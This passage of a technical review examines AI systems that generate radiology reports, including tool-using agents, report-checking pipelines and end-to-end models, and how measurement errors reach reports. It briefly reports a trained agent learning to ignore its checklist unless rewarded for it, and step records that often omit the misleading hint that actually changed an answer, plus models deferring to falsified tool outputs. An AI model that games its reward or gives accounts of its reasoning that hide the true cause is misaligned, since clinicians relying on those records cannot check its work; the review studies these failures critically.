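| Seven agents with the workflows | 66.9% | 71.5% | 49.1% |
| Seven agents with workflows and similar cases | 73.6% | 74.6% | 53.2% |

Giving one agent the workflows, which specify the measurements, added between 0.6 and 3.0 points. Retrieving similar cases added more on every test, between 3.1 and 6.7 points. The developers did not test the system without the measuring scripts, so the measurements' own contribution is unknown. The comparison also lacks Qwen3-VL without tools, which would show how much the tools add to the underlying model.

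The full system takes an average of 41 seconds for a ChestAgentBench question and 85 seconds for a report. A single agent takes 25 seconds for a question and 50 seconds for a report, and uses about a third of the computing time.

#### RadAgent for chest CT

*RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to choose tools instead of giving it detailed workflows. The model, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, starts from a report drafted by CT-CHAT and works through a checklist of nine areas, such as the airways, heart and bones. It updates a list of findings after each tool call, then turns the final list into a report.

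| Job | Tools |
|---|---|
| Drafting a report | CT-CHAT |
| Answering questions about the whole scan | CT-CHAT |
| Answering questions about selected slices | Gemma 3 |
| Estimating the probability of 18 conditions | A classifier built on CT-CLIP |
| Marking organs, or fluid around the lungs and heart | Two segmentation tools |
| Picking slices | Three programs |
| Adjusting the contrast | One program |

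None of these ten tools returns a size. A few lines of code could compute a volume from the masks that the segmentation tools produce, but the only tools that take a mask as input use it to pick slices.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained the agent by reinforcement learning, as MedVision's team did in its second stage. Each attempt's score depended mainly on whether the report's findings matched the radiologist's. The right abnormality with a wrong or missing location earned half credit. Smaller parts of the score rewarded successful tool calls, variety, and steps whose output was used later. After 90 of the 150 training steps, another language model also began to score how well the agent followed the checklist. Without this added score, the agent learned to ignore the checklist.

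The trained agent settled into a narrow routine of getting a draft report from CT-CHAT, running the classifier and then questioning CT-CHAT repeatedly. Its instructions are to settle contradictions by majority agreement between tools, calling more tools if necessary. But CT-CHAT writes the draft and answers most of the questions about it, so the draft and the answers are not independent votes. This limits how well the agent can check its own findings.

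In one example, the draft mentions slight emphysema and nodules a few millimetres across, but the classifier rates both as unlikely, with a probability of 43% for nodules. The agent then questions CT-CHAT about each area, and the final report keeps both findings. The trace, which Roschewitz and colleagues condensed, contains no step that settles the disagreement. The report still gives no exact size or location for the nodules, and it adds: "Devices like catheters, tubes, lines, pacemakers, or surgical clips were present." That sentence repeats the checklist's list of examples, so a doctor can't tell which device the patient has.

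Choosing tools case by case does let the agent recover when a tool fails. In another example, CT-CHAT returned a request for the scan instead of answering a question about devices. The agent then extracted five evenly spaced slices and passed the question to Gemma 3, which described catheters and a surgical clip and gave their positions. A fixed sequence of tools would need a rule written in advance to handle that failure.

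The agent's reports were better than CT-CHAT's, although still poor. Averaged over 18 conditions, its F1 on the main test set was 5.8 points higher than CT-CHAT's (about 22% versus 16%). With all findings pooled, it was 5.1 points higher (about 33% versus 27%). The trained agent also beat CT-CHAT on scans from another hospital. Before training, the same agent with the same tools had a higher average F1 than CT-CHAT, but its pooled F1 on the other hospital's scans was lower. Training the agent to choose tools therefore helped beyond giving it access to them.

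Roschewitz and colleagues chose F1 because GREEN, the metric on which Baharoon's team raised scores by adding stock sentences, can give a worse report a higher score. In their example, a report that copied the normal findings but said there was no fluid around the lungs, when there was a large collection, scored 0.88, while a short report that correctly mentioned the fluid scored 0.22.

Another test added a misleading hint to the prompt, either suggesting a condition that the patient didn't have or denying one that was present. The agent kept 83.7% of the findings it had originally got right, while CT-CHAT kept 58.9% of its own. When a hint did change the agent's answer, the record of its steps mentioned the hint in 37% of cases, while CT-CHAT's reports never did. So the record is useful for checking the agent's work, but it often leaves out the real reason for a conclusion.

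Ye and colleagues warn that a successful tool call doesn't show that an agent chose the right tool or interpreted its output correctly. For example, every call in the RadAgent trace worked, but the report still described the nodules vaguely. Adding a tool that measures nodules would be simple, but Roschewitz and colleagues note that the agent learned to use one set of tools and may need retraining when the set changes.

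### Checking the numbers in a finished report

A language model can also order measurements after a report exists. Heiman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactCheXcker*, built a system that corrects the numbers in chest X-ray reports without changing the model that wrote them. It works in three steps:

1. GPT-4o mini reads the report and lists what needs measuring, such as the distance from a breathing tube to the carina, the point where the windpipe divides.
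2. A language model writes a short Python program for each item, using a library of functions that find objects and measure them. The system then runs the program on the X-ray.
3. GPT-4o mini rewrites the report with the new values. If the program can't find the object, the sentence about it is deleted.

For a breathing tube, the core of the program would look like this:

```
tube = image.find("endotracheal tube")
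carina = image.find("carina")
return image.distance(tube[0], carina[0])
```

The functions call trained models to locate the two points, then use the pixel spacing in the image file to convert the distance between them to centimetres. The language model chooses the functions but doesn't estimate any positions itself.

The language model doesn't judge the result either. A tube should end 3 to 7 cm above the carina, but GPT-4o mini could not reliably tell whether a number was above or below a threshold, so Heiman and colleagues wrote a fixed rule to make the comparison.

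They tested only breathing tubes, which account for 78% of the measurements in reports from the 11 models they studied. The X-rays came from a public test set of 2,288 examinations, and 182 of the radiologists' reports mentioned a tube.

| Average over 11 report-writing models | Original reports | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the tube's distance from the carina | 1.93 cm | 0.82 cm |
| Share of reported tubes that were real | 49% | 65% |
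| Precision in judging the tube's placement | 84% | 94% |

The average error fell by 58%. (Heiman and colleagues report a 135% improvement because they divide the reduction by the new error instead of the old one.) Part of the reduction may come from the system adding distances to reports that mention a tube without giving one. The scoring treated a missing distance as 0 cm, which is a large error if the true distance is 4 cm.

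Error fell after checking for ten of the 11 models. RadFM's error rose from 0.65 to 1.04 cm, but the model mentioned only about 5% of the tubes, or roughly nine cases. Before checking, errors ranged from 0.65 to 3.82 cm. Afterward, nine of the 11 models had errors between 0.66 and 0.99 cm, because the same tool supplied the number regardless of which model wrote the report.

That tool has an average error of 0.94 cm across the test set, which is large compared with the 4 cm range of correct positions. If a tube ends 3.5 cm above the carina and the tool measures 2.6 cm, the rule will wrongly flag the tube as too low. Radiologists reviewed 20 failures and found that the tool had mistaken another tube for the breathing tube in 12. In seven, haze on the X-ray hid the carina, and in one the image was rotated.

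The system also can't add a tube that the report never mentions. Heiman and colleagues tried to fix this by running it on every X-ray, but the model that detects tubes produces too many false positives. It finds 99% of real tubes, but only 57% of the tubes it detects are real. MedVersa's reports had the highest share of real tubes, at 73%. Running the system on every X-ray lowered that share to 57%, whereas the standard check had raised it to 80%.

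The function library can compute the diameter of a nodule, but Heiman and colleagues had no model that could find nodules, so they did not test lesion sizes.

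## How do measurement errors reach the report?

A number in a report can match the software's output and still be wrong about the patient. When FactCheXcker corrected a distance for a breathing tube, the new value sometimes described a different tube. Such errors can start in the segmentation mask, in the choice of features, or when the language model interprets a value.

### A report that passes its own checks

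Mansour, Elshenawy and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic AI Workflow for Liver Lesion Segmentation and Structured Radiology Reporting*, describe a system in which every number has a traceable source. It works like this:

1. Pretrained segmentation models mark the liver, its eight segments and any lesions on a CT scan taken with contrast dye.
2. Fixed code counts the lesions and computes their volumes. It takes each lesion's size from its bounding box, with the problems that brings, and assigns the lesion to the segment it overlaps most.
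3. A separate model, RADAR, estimates probabilities for 18 liver findings. These add context but can't change the measurements.
4. A language model puts the measurements into a form with fixed fields, such as location, volume and size.
5. Software checks the form's structure and compares each number with the measurement record. It flags any number that has no source.

A radiologist then sees the report next to the CT slices, with the masks drawn on them, and can edit it before approving it.

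The team tested the segmentation on 51 scans from a public collection. The liver masks were very good, with a Dice score of 0.947, but the lesion masks scored only 0.63. Lesion sensitivity was 75.6% and positive predictive value was 68.9%. For every ten real lesions, this means:

- The system finds 10 × 0.756 = 7.6 of them and misses 2.4.
- It reports 7.6 / 0.689 = 11.0 lesions in total.
- Of those 11.0, 3.4 are false.

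The report therefore lists about eleven lesions, each with a volume, a size and a liver segment. Three or four of them don't exist, and two or three real ones are missing. Every number still matches its source, so the report passes the check. Mansour and colleagues write that their checks "do not validate segmentation accuracy", and they did not measure the accuracy of the finished reports.

The system made 0.70 false detections per scan, or about 36 in total. This rate and the percentages imply that it reported about 115 lesions, of which 79 were real, and missed about 26. An earlier segmentation system, tested on different scans, found a smaller share of the real lesions (65.7%), but a larger share of its reported lesions were real (80.2%). A number check would pass the reports from either system despite these errors.

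### How a small error grows

Volume depends on the cube of the diameter, so a diameter that is 10% too large gives a volume that is 33% too large (1.1³ = 1.33). The invented cyst would measure 24.2 mm instead of 22 mm, and 7.4 mL instead of 5.6 mL.

The same error at the edge of a mask matters more for a small lesion. If a mask extends one 0.7 mm voxel too far on every side, it adds 1.4 mm to the measured diameter of a round lesion, whatever its size.

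| True diameter | Measured diameter | Error in diameter | Error in volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm | 7.4 mm | 23% | 88% |
| 10 mm | 11.4 mm | 14% | 48% |
| 22 mm | 23.4 mm | 6% | 20% |
| 40 mm | 41.4 mm | 4% | 11% |

In lung cancer screening, such errors can change a patient's category. According to *LUCQUE* (2026), a paper on a screening dataset from Quebec, the Lung-RADS grading scheme has volume thresholds at 34, 113, 268 and 1,767 mm³, which correspond to diameters of 4, 6, 8 and 15 mm for round nodules. A round 7.5 mm nodule has a volume of 221 mm³. If the software measures its diameter 10% too wide, the calculated volume rises to 294 mm³, which is over the 268 mm³ threshold.

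Scoring methods may miss this error. *RadMatch* flags a size only if it is missing or differs from the radiologist's by more than 20% and at least 2 mm. The nodule's diameter is wrong by 0.75 mm, so *RadMatch* would count it as correct.

Comparing two scans can increase a measurement error or cancel it. If a 10 mm nodule measures 11 mm on one scan and 9 mm on the next, its volume seems to have fallen by 45% although the nodule has not changed. If both measurements are 10% too large, the errors cancel and the software correctly reports no growth.

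### From a faulty mask to a faulty report

BTReport's factuality scores rose when its masks improved, which suggests that mask errors carry through to the text. Orlando, Papotti and colleagues (2026) studied this more directly for chest CT in *MedScribe*. In their system, Llama 3.1 8B calls tools that measure organs and abnormalities from masks. For each finding, the system looks up the three reference scans with the closest measurements and gives the language model the sentences radiologists wrote about those scans.

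A mask that spreads beyond the lungs makes their measured volume too large, so the team selected the 259 scans with the largest measured lung volumes. On these scans, the average F1 for 18 abnormalities was 0.234, compared with 0.323 on the full test set. For the ten lung-related abnormalities, it was 0.230, compared with 0.312.

Orlando and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that the error spreads specifically through the affected organ. The averages imply that F1 for the other eight abnormalities, such as an enlarged heart, fell from about 0.34 to 0.24, a slightly larger drop than for the lung abnormalities. Some of these patients may have had large lungs, for example from emphysema, rather than faulty masks. Faulty lung masks may therefore explain only part of the drop in report quality on these scans.

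### Radiologists as a safeguard

Having a radiologist check the masks, a commonly suggested safeguard, catches false lesions more easily than missed ones. In the liver system, a false lesion is outlined on the slice, so the radiologist can look at it and delete it. To find a missed lesion, which has no outline, the radiologist has to read the whole liver as if the software had not run, which removes much of the time saved.

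Software could narrow the search for mask errors. *MISeg-Agent* (2026) describes a model that takes a scan and its mask and predicts whether each voxel is correctly labelled, wrongly included or wrongly left out. It doesn't need access to the model that produced the mask, so it can check masks from different sources. But it is also a trained model, and it can miss the same lesion that the segmentation model missed.

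Review also works only if radiologists are willing to overrule the software. Three studies tested how readers respond when it is wrong:

- **Mammograms.** *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested categories. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The suggestions came from a simulated AI system.
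- **Brain scans.** *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers assess scans with and without AI marks, some of which were false.
- **Breast cases.** Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written cases that included a line with an AI-estimated cancer risk as a percentage.

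| Study | Comparison | Least experienced readers | Most experienced readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly | Right suggestion, then wrong one | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| Brain scans rated normal | No AI, then false AI mark | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
| Breast cases managed correctly | Right percentage, then wrong one | 77.3% → 45.3% | 90.7% → 89.3% |

The breast study is closest to the problem of a precise but wrong number. Its wrong estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points. For the cancer cases, the early-stage residents' management accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 3 out of 5, compared with 1 for the advanced residents.

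The study has no version of the cases without an AI estimate, so it can't show how much wrong estimates hurt or right ones helped. Each estimate also came with a written interpretation, which may have influenced the residents more than the percentage did. ChatGPT wrote the cases as text, so the residents had no images to check.

None of these studies tested a wrong diameter, and a 10% error in diameter would be much harder to notice than a risk estimate that is off by 40 points. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* warns that radiologists who read a cancer patient's follow-up scans in order tend to confirm the previous measurement. In its example, a radiologist measured two liver lesions over nine examinations and judged the disease stable, but a direct comparison of the second and eighth examinations showed clear growth. A software measurement already on the screen could influence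 a radiologist in the same way. Radiologists could avoid this by measuring some lesions before they see the software's values.

### Passing on the uncertainty

Another way to handle measurement error is to give the language model a range instead of a single number. *Quantifying Volumetric Risk* (Alijani, Aghaee Meibodi and Najjaran, 2026) does this for brain tumours. Its segmentation model draws a cautious mask, a middle one and a generous one. The method then compares the masks' volumes with true volumes on a separate set of scans and widens the range until it should contain the true volume 90% of the time.

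The width of the range, divided by the middle volume, gives a confidence level:

| Width of the range | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Under 35% | High |
| 35% to 60% | Moderate |
| Over 60% | Low |

For a volume of 5.6 mL with a range of 4.8 to 6.6 mL, the range is 1.8 mL wide, or 32% of the volume, so the confidence is high. GPT-4o receives the image, the mask, the volumes and the confidence level, along with an instruction to write more cautiously when confidence is low.

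In tests on real brain scans and synthetic CT scans, the ranges contained the true volume about as often as intended. The 90% figure is an average for each type of tissue, so it doesn't guarantee anything about one patient. Only one radiologist assessed the resulting reports, and the team calls that assessment preliminary.

*ConRad* (2026) extends this kind of range from volume to other measurements computed from masks. Orlando and colleagues suggest a simpler signal for their own system, based on how many of the three retrieved cases show a given finding, but they haven't built it yet.

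These methods can show a reader that a lesion's edge is blurred, but they give a range only for lesions the software measured, so they don't help with a lesion it didn't mark.

### Findings that the list leaves out

The liver system's fixed list of measurements includes neither density nor margin, so a 22 mm cyst and a 22 mm tumour in the same place would have identical measurements. The guidance from Gore and colleagues treats the two very differently, but only RADAR's probabilities could distinguish them.

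MedScribe shows the effect on whole reports. It has tools for fluid around the lungs and for calcium in the heart's arteries, but no useful features for enlarged lymph nodes or for a hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest).

The usual response is to give a model the image as well. Orlando and colleagues tried a version of this in which a vision-language model drafts the report and MedScribe then revises the draft using its own measurements. The table gives F1 scores with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, writing the draft.

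| Finding | Measurements only | Gemini only | Gemini's draft, revised with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Calcium in the heart's arteries | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Lung opacity (a hazy or dense area) | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Enlarged lymph nodes | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Hiatal hernia | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Average of 18 findings | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

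The draft recovered very little of what the measurements left out, and the combination scored lower on average than the measurements alone. The combination also did worse than Gemini alone on lung opacity, which Gemini detected better than the measurements did. The language model had no rule for settling conflicts between the draft and the measurements. A stronger drafter might fill more of the gaps, but the language model would still need a good way to decide which source to trust.

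### Whether the image helps a model catch errors

A language model that receives the image could in principle detect a wrong measurement. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a small pilot study, tested this by giving AI agents false findings from an image-analysis tool. At all four levels of model, accuracy fell below the same model's accuracy without the tool. The drop was 75 percentage points for the weakest model and 5.6 for the strongest, and it was statistically significant only for the two weakest.

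The middle models looked more resistant to the false finding than they were. Claude Sonnet 5 did not call the tool in 7 of its 15 cases, so it did not receive the false finding in those. It was wrong in 3 of the 8 cases where it did receive it.

*Not All Evidence Is Admissible* (2026) reports a similar pattern with more than one piece of evidence. An agent that accepts every tool output does worse as more of those outputs are wrong. The paper's example is a wrong cup-to-disc ratio, an eye measurement that doctors use to check for glaucoma. The ratio is relevant to the question, so a filter that removes irrelevant results would let it through. In the SelfCue experiments on chest CT, the model likewise had the image but still repeated most of the errors on its list.

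A fault in an image can mislead both the tool and the language model. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, tested an agent for skin images whose tool and language model both worked from a faulty image. In one set-up, both gave the same wrong answer in 71% of the faulty cases. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always agree, so comparing them can't reveal the error. Checking for disagreement caught only 29% of the failures in that set-up and 57% in another.

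### Numbers with little diagnostic value

A correct measurement can also be useless for diagnosis. In *Towards Responsible Multimodal Medical Reasoning via Context-Aligned Vision-Language Models*, Khan, Chhabriya and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers with different inputs on 1,000 chest X-ray studies.

| Input | AUC |
|---|---|
| Image statistics | 0.555 |
| Report text | 0.918 |
| Image statistics and report text | 0.921 |

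The statistics alone were barely better than guessing and added almost nothing to the text. But this isn't a fair test of measured features, because the statistics described brightness and texture and included no lesion mask, size or heart-to-chest ratio. A 22 mm nodule that is 20 brightness levels brighter than its surroundings covers 0.3% of an X-ray 350 mm square, so it raises the average brightness by only 0.06 levels. A slightly different exposure would hide that change.

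The text also had an unfair advantage because it was the radiologist's report on the same X-ray, and such reports often contain the answer. In CheXpert, another collection, the text is shorter and the image statistics did better instead. They reached 0.71, while the text reached 0.50, which is no better than chance.

The study does show that extra numbers can hinder a model. When LLaVA, a general vision-language model, wrote reports from the image and the text, their overlap with the radiologists' wording was 0.471 on ROUGE-L. The score fell to 0.417 when LLaVA was also given the image statistics and a summary of where another network had focused.

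Defenders of measured features would argue that the features have to match the diagnosis, and *CARE-X* offers some support. It tested Qwen3-VL on X-rays of 122 patients with enlarged aortas confirmed by CT. The model recognised 94.3% of the cases with tools that measured the relevant structures, compared with 83.6% when given only the image with the structures outlined. All the patients had the condition, though, so the test doesn't show how many healthy people the tools would wrongly flag.

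### Thresholds that the model gets wrong

The language model can also misread a correct number. In another set of tests, *CARE-X* took its reference answers from the same measuring method that the model's tools used, so the results are weak evidence that the measurements were right, but they help isolate the model's own mistakes. On 2,175 X-rays, Qwen3-VL misjudged whether the heart was enlarged in about 110 cases (5%), even though it had been told which way the X-ray was taken. In one type of error, the model stated that a measured ratio of 0.51 was at least 0.55. Such errors were concentrated near the thresholds.

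The model did worse when it had to infer the direction of the X-ray beam, because the threshold depends on that direction. For widening of the central part of the chest, specificity fell from 99.5% with the true direction to 74.8% with the model's guess.

Nowroozi, Bondarenko and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks*, studied this using only text. They gave four language models 300 reports of each of four types and set six tasks. In three, the models had to give a number, such as the size of the largest lung nodule. In the other three, they had to apply a threshold. For example, the upper limit for a normal bile duct was 6 mm up to age 60, plus 0.1 mm for each later year, or 7.5 mm at age 75.

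| Task | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | DeepSeek R1 distilled (8 billion) | o1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest lung nodule | 95.3% | 97.7% | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Widest bile duct | 86.0% | 96.3% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Lowest bone density score | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Highly active area on a PET scan | 62.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 99.7% |
| Osteoporosis | 79.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |
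| Widened bile duct | 96.0% | 96.7% | 98.7% | 99.0% |

Llama's most common mistake on the PET task, made in 75 cases, was to assume activity values that the report didn't contain. The two OpenAI models made no apparent arithmetic or comparison errors. Their mistakes mostly involved medical terms, such as confusing one bile duct with another.

Requiring a fixed output format made the smaller models much less accurate. When Llama was asked to give only a number, its accuracy on the bone density score fell from 98.7% to 37.3%, while the OpenAI models' accuracy barely changed. Some of the drop came from stricter scoring, which counted any extra words as an error, but software that passes values from one step to the next needs that strictness.

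Newer reasoning models therefore seem unlikely to misapply a simple threshold. Smaller models still matter because a hospital can run them without sending patient data elsewhere, and MedScribe uses the Llama model that did worst here.

Nowroozi and colleagues suggest having the language model extract values and fixed rules do the comparison, as FactCheXcker does for breathing tubes. This removes the comparison error, but the rule still needs the right input. Ye and colleagues warn that an agent may pick the wrong series of images from a patient's scan. A fixed rule would then run without error on the wrong images, for example by applying the fatty-liver threshold to a scan taken with contrast dye.

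## Can a model trained end to end make separate measurement unnecessary?

A measuring system can fail when it turns a mask into a feature list or when it passes that list to a language model. An end-to-end model has neither step, because one trained network produces the text directly from the scan. If its descriptions were specific and accurate enough, hospitals wouldn't need separate measuring software.

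Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, argue that general-purpose models struggle with medical images largely because they have no access to private clinical data. Applied to vague reports, the argument runs like this:

1. Journals and websites publish selected images with short captions, which often leave out sizes.
2. Hospitals hold far more scans, each with a report by a radiologist who read the whole examination, and many of these reports give sizes.
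3. A model that trains on enough hospital scans learns what a 9 mm lesion looks like and also that radiologists write its size down.

If this is right, vague wording will fade as clinical training data grows. The training objective would help, because as more reports state a size, a model needs less certainty before a sentence with a size becomes its most likely output.

But a model can only learn to write what radiologists write. In the hospital reports that Bassi and colleagues checked, radiologists often gave diameters but never volumes or densities. More reports of this kind could teach a model to state diameters, but not volumes.

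### Neuro-VL

Zhao and colleagues tested the argument on brain imaging. They collected 961,683 MRI and CT examinations, each with a radiologist's report, from about 440,000 patients at Michigan Medicine, a US hospital system. The examinations dated from 1995 to 2025. They trained their model, Neuro-VL, on 911,506 of them and held back those from July 2025 onwards, along with all earlier scans of the same patients.

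They built the model in three steps:

1. They trained an image encoder to match each examination with its own report and not with another patient's. Half of the score came from matching the whole report summary and half from matching one randomly chosen sentence, so a small finding that takes up a single sentence also counted.
2. They connected the encoder to Qwen3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and trained the connection to reproduce the report summaries.
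3. They trained the whole model on 740,000 questions and answers, which OpenAI's GPT-5 models had written from the reports. Each answer lists the scans provided, describes and interprets the findings, and then gives a conclusion.

The list of scans is there because earlier versions of the model described findings on types of scan that the patient hadn't had.

Each scan is input as 48 slices of 224 × 224 pixels. The encoder cuts it into blocks 6 slices deep and 16 pixels square, and the connector merges the blocks in groups of four. That leaves 8 × 7 × 7 = 392 tokens per scan. If the image is 224 mm wide, one token covers a square 32 mm across, which is coarser than in MedGemma 1.5.

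#### Diagnosing, locating and describing

The test set, NeuroBench, has 31,975 questions with fixed answers and 3,933 report-writing tasks. It combines held-back Michigan scans with 24 public datasets. The questions ask where an abnormality is, what it looks like and what disease it shows.

| Compared with | Neuro-VL's average lead in accuracy | Reports preferred for each one not preferred |
|---|---|---|
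| GPT-5.4 | 15.9 points | 2.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 16.9 points | 5.0 |
| NeuroVFM, an earlier brain-imaging model | 23.0 points | – |

Neuro-VL beat GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 on 16 of the 17 combinations of task and dataset group, and beat NeuroVFM on all 17. On children's scans it answered 89.2% of questions correctly, compared with 61.8% for GPT-5.4 and 65.1% for Gemma 4. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4, so its lead over the best general model may now be smaller.

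Neuro-VL's language model has only 8 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain its lead. Clinical data is the obvious explanation, but hospital data alone didn't guarantee a lead over general models. NeuroVFM, which comes from the same laboratory and also learned from hospital scans, averaged about 7 points below GPT-5.4. The test may have lowered its accuracy, because NeuroVFM writes only findings and GPT-5.4 had to answer the questions from NeuroVFM's text. Zhao and colleagues report no versions of Neuro-VL trained on a tenth or half of the data, which would have directly tested the effect of the amount of data.

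The questions also favour Neuro-VL to some extent. GPT-5 models wrote both its training questions and many of the test questions, so it was trained on the format. Where a dataset had lesion masks, the team kept only scans whose lesions were larger than that dataset's median, so small lesions, which are the hardest to find and measure, are underrepresented.

#### Sizes

Neuro-VL's reports can include sizes. One published example describes a lesion in the right frontal lobe as about 1.5 × 1.5 cm, and another describes a collection of blood that has grown to 2.1 cm. An end-to-end model trained on routine reports can therefore avoid the most obvious kind of vagueness, which is leaving out sizes.

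The model's size estimates are much less impressive than its diagnoses. Zhao and colleagues had a version of the model estimate the three dimensions of the main tumour on public MRI scans of gliomas and meningiomas, and compared the estimates with expert masks.

| Direction | Average error | Error as a share of a 40 mm tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Front to back | 9.1 mm | 23% |
| Side to side | 7.2 mm | 18% |
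| Top to bottom | 8.2 mm | 21% |

If a tumour measures 40 mm in every direction and Neuro-VL overestimates each dimension by its average error, the estimated volume is 75% too high. All three average errors also exceed the 5 mm that counts as growth in most cancer trials. The team took five answers per scan and counted only valid measurements. It tested no other model on this task, so Neuro-VL's size estimates can't be ranked against those of other models.

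Some of the error may come from different definitions of size. The true values were the sides of an upright box around the tumour, while radiologists usually write the longest diameter. For the tilted 30 × 12 mm ellipse described earlier, the two measurements differ by 7 mm. A model that learned from radiologists' reports could therefore give a reasonable diameter and still appear wrong.

The report comparisons give little information about sizes. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each pair of reports with the radiologist's, and it was told to treat exact measurements as approximations unless the difference changed something like severity. A report that gives a tumour's size as 30 mm could therefore easily tie with one that gives 36 mm. The instruction is sensible for judging overall quality, and the model agreed with three clinical experts nearly as well as they agreed with each other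 (0.55 compared with 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

#### Change over time and misleading prompts

Zhao and colleagues then trained the model on 230,000 more examples that pair an old examination with a new one. It scored 87.5% on questions about how findings had changed, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4, and 96.9% on questions about the overall course of the disease, compared with 86.5%. The model answers these questions by choosing from fixed options, such as that a lesion has grown, so it can be correct without measuring the change in millimetres.

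Its reports on follow-up scans beat GPT-5.4's by only 1.4 to 1. The judge's published instructions are to ignore statements about change since an earlier scan, so if the team used them here, the comparison barely measured how well the reports described change.

Neuro-VL's clearest advantage is that it resists leading questions. For part of its training, the team paired questions based on one patient's report with another patient's scan, and the correct answers pointed out the false assumptions.

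| Test | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scan, neutral request | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Normal scan, request assumes a disease and its location | 97.3% | 51.4% |
| Tumour or stroke, request names the right diagnosis | 95.1% | 99.6% |
| Tumour or stroke, request names the wrong one | 90.2% | 44.5% |

The percentages are the share of answers that avoided inventing a serious abnormality or that kept the correct diagnosis. GPT-5.4 accepted many false assumptions in the questions, even though it was instructed to check whether the scan supported them. A language model that accepts a false premise from a user may also accept a false value from a measurement tool.

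### MedGemma and RADAR

Google's MedGemma covers many kinds of medical image instead of one part of the body. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, published in *Nature Medicine* in October 2026, describes two versions that take images, with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. They accept text, images or both, and they write text. Any diameter they write is a prediction, and the larger model did very badly on lesion sizes in the MedVision tests.

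Its reports are more useful than that result suggests. According to Frontier's 2026 summary of the paper, a single chest radiologist rated 68% of its reports on normal X-rays as equal to or better than the originals, but only 49% of its reports on abnormal ones. The radiologist knew which reports came from the model. The gap between normal and abnormal scans would be expected if the model had learned standard phrases better than signs of disease.

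MedGemma 1.5 is a rough test of the argument from scale, because Google added 282,963 CT and 167,674 MRI examinations to its training data. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* gives figures for how accurately the model classified conditions before and after this addition.

| Whole-scan classification | MedGemma 1 (4 billion) | MedGemma 1.5 (4 billion) | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 58.2% | 61.1% | 62.9% |
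| MRI | 51.3% | 64.7% | 60.3% |

The MRI gain is large, but nearly 283,000 CT examinations added only about three points, which left MedGemma 1.5 behind a general-purpose model. Google kept the image encoder frozen during this training, so only the language model learned from the new scans, and any detail the encoder had failed to capture was still missing. Someone who believes in scale could fairly answer that the CT result doesn't show what the same data would achieve if the encoder were trained too.

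RADAR, from Alibaba's research institute DAMO Academy and hospital partners in China, reads abdominal CT scans taken with contrast dye. *Science* published it in September 2026. According to the developers' data page, the model was trained on more than 400,000 examinations. It learned without hand-labelled lesions, from 15 million pairs that each match one part of the anatomy with the report text about it. Linking the liver's voxels to the sentence about the liver keeps a small lesion from being lost among millions of normal voxels elsewhere in the scan.

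RADAR covers 146 findings in 18 structures. Its average AUC was 0.913 on nearly 40,000 routine examinations, according to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper. On 300 patients, RADAR did better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists, who judged the images without the history and laboratory results they would normally have. When the radiologists used RADAR, their sensitivity rose by about 10% and their reading time fell by 30.7%.

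These are strong results for detection, but the tests score whether a finding such as a liver cyst is present, not its diameter. The developers' files include organ masks made with a separate segmentation program. Code could use these masks to compute the volume of a liver, but not the size of a lesion inside it. RADAR probably also supplied the finding probabilities in the liver workflow by Mansour and colleagues, where other software did the measuring.

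### Putting spatial information inside the model

Other designs keep one model but give it more information about where things are. The simplest is to train it to draw boxes. Google trained MedGemma 1.5 this way, using reinforcement learning on 39,968 chest X-rays with boxes marked around parts of the anatomy. Its boxes overlapped the reference boxes by 38.0%, measured as intersection over union, up from 3.1% for the earlier 4-billion-parameter model.

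The gain is large, but the boxes are still too inaccurate to measure with. Two boxes of equal size with an intersection over union of 38% share about 55% of their area. If both are 100 mm wide and one is shifted only sideways, it is about 45 mm out of place. Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model, scored 39.1% on the same test.

A second design gives the language model features taken from segmentation masks. MAIRA-Seg, a Microsoft model for chest X-rays, does this, and so does a 2025 system based on LLaVA. Separate segmentation models first mark structures on the image. The usual next step is to average the encoder's outputs over the patches inside each mask:

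$$z_M = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} v_i$$

Here *M* is the set of patches in the mask and each $v_i$ is the encoder's list of numbers for one patch. The language model receives $z_M$ as an extra token for that structure, alongside the ordinary image tokens.

MAIRA-Seg wrote better reports than comparable models without masks on a public collection of chest X-rays. But averaging over patches keeps the region's appearance and discards its size. A lesion covering 4 patches and one covering 40 give the same $z_M$ if their tissue looks alike, because the formula divides by the number of patches. The model has to get the size from another input, such as a second token that encodes the mask's shape. Even then, the language model has to convert that token into millimetres, whereas code would count the voxels.

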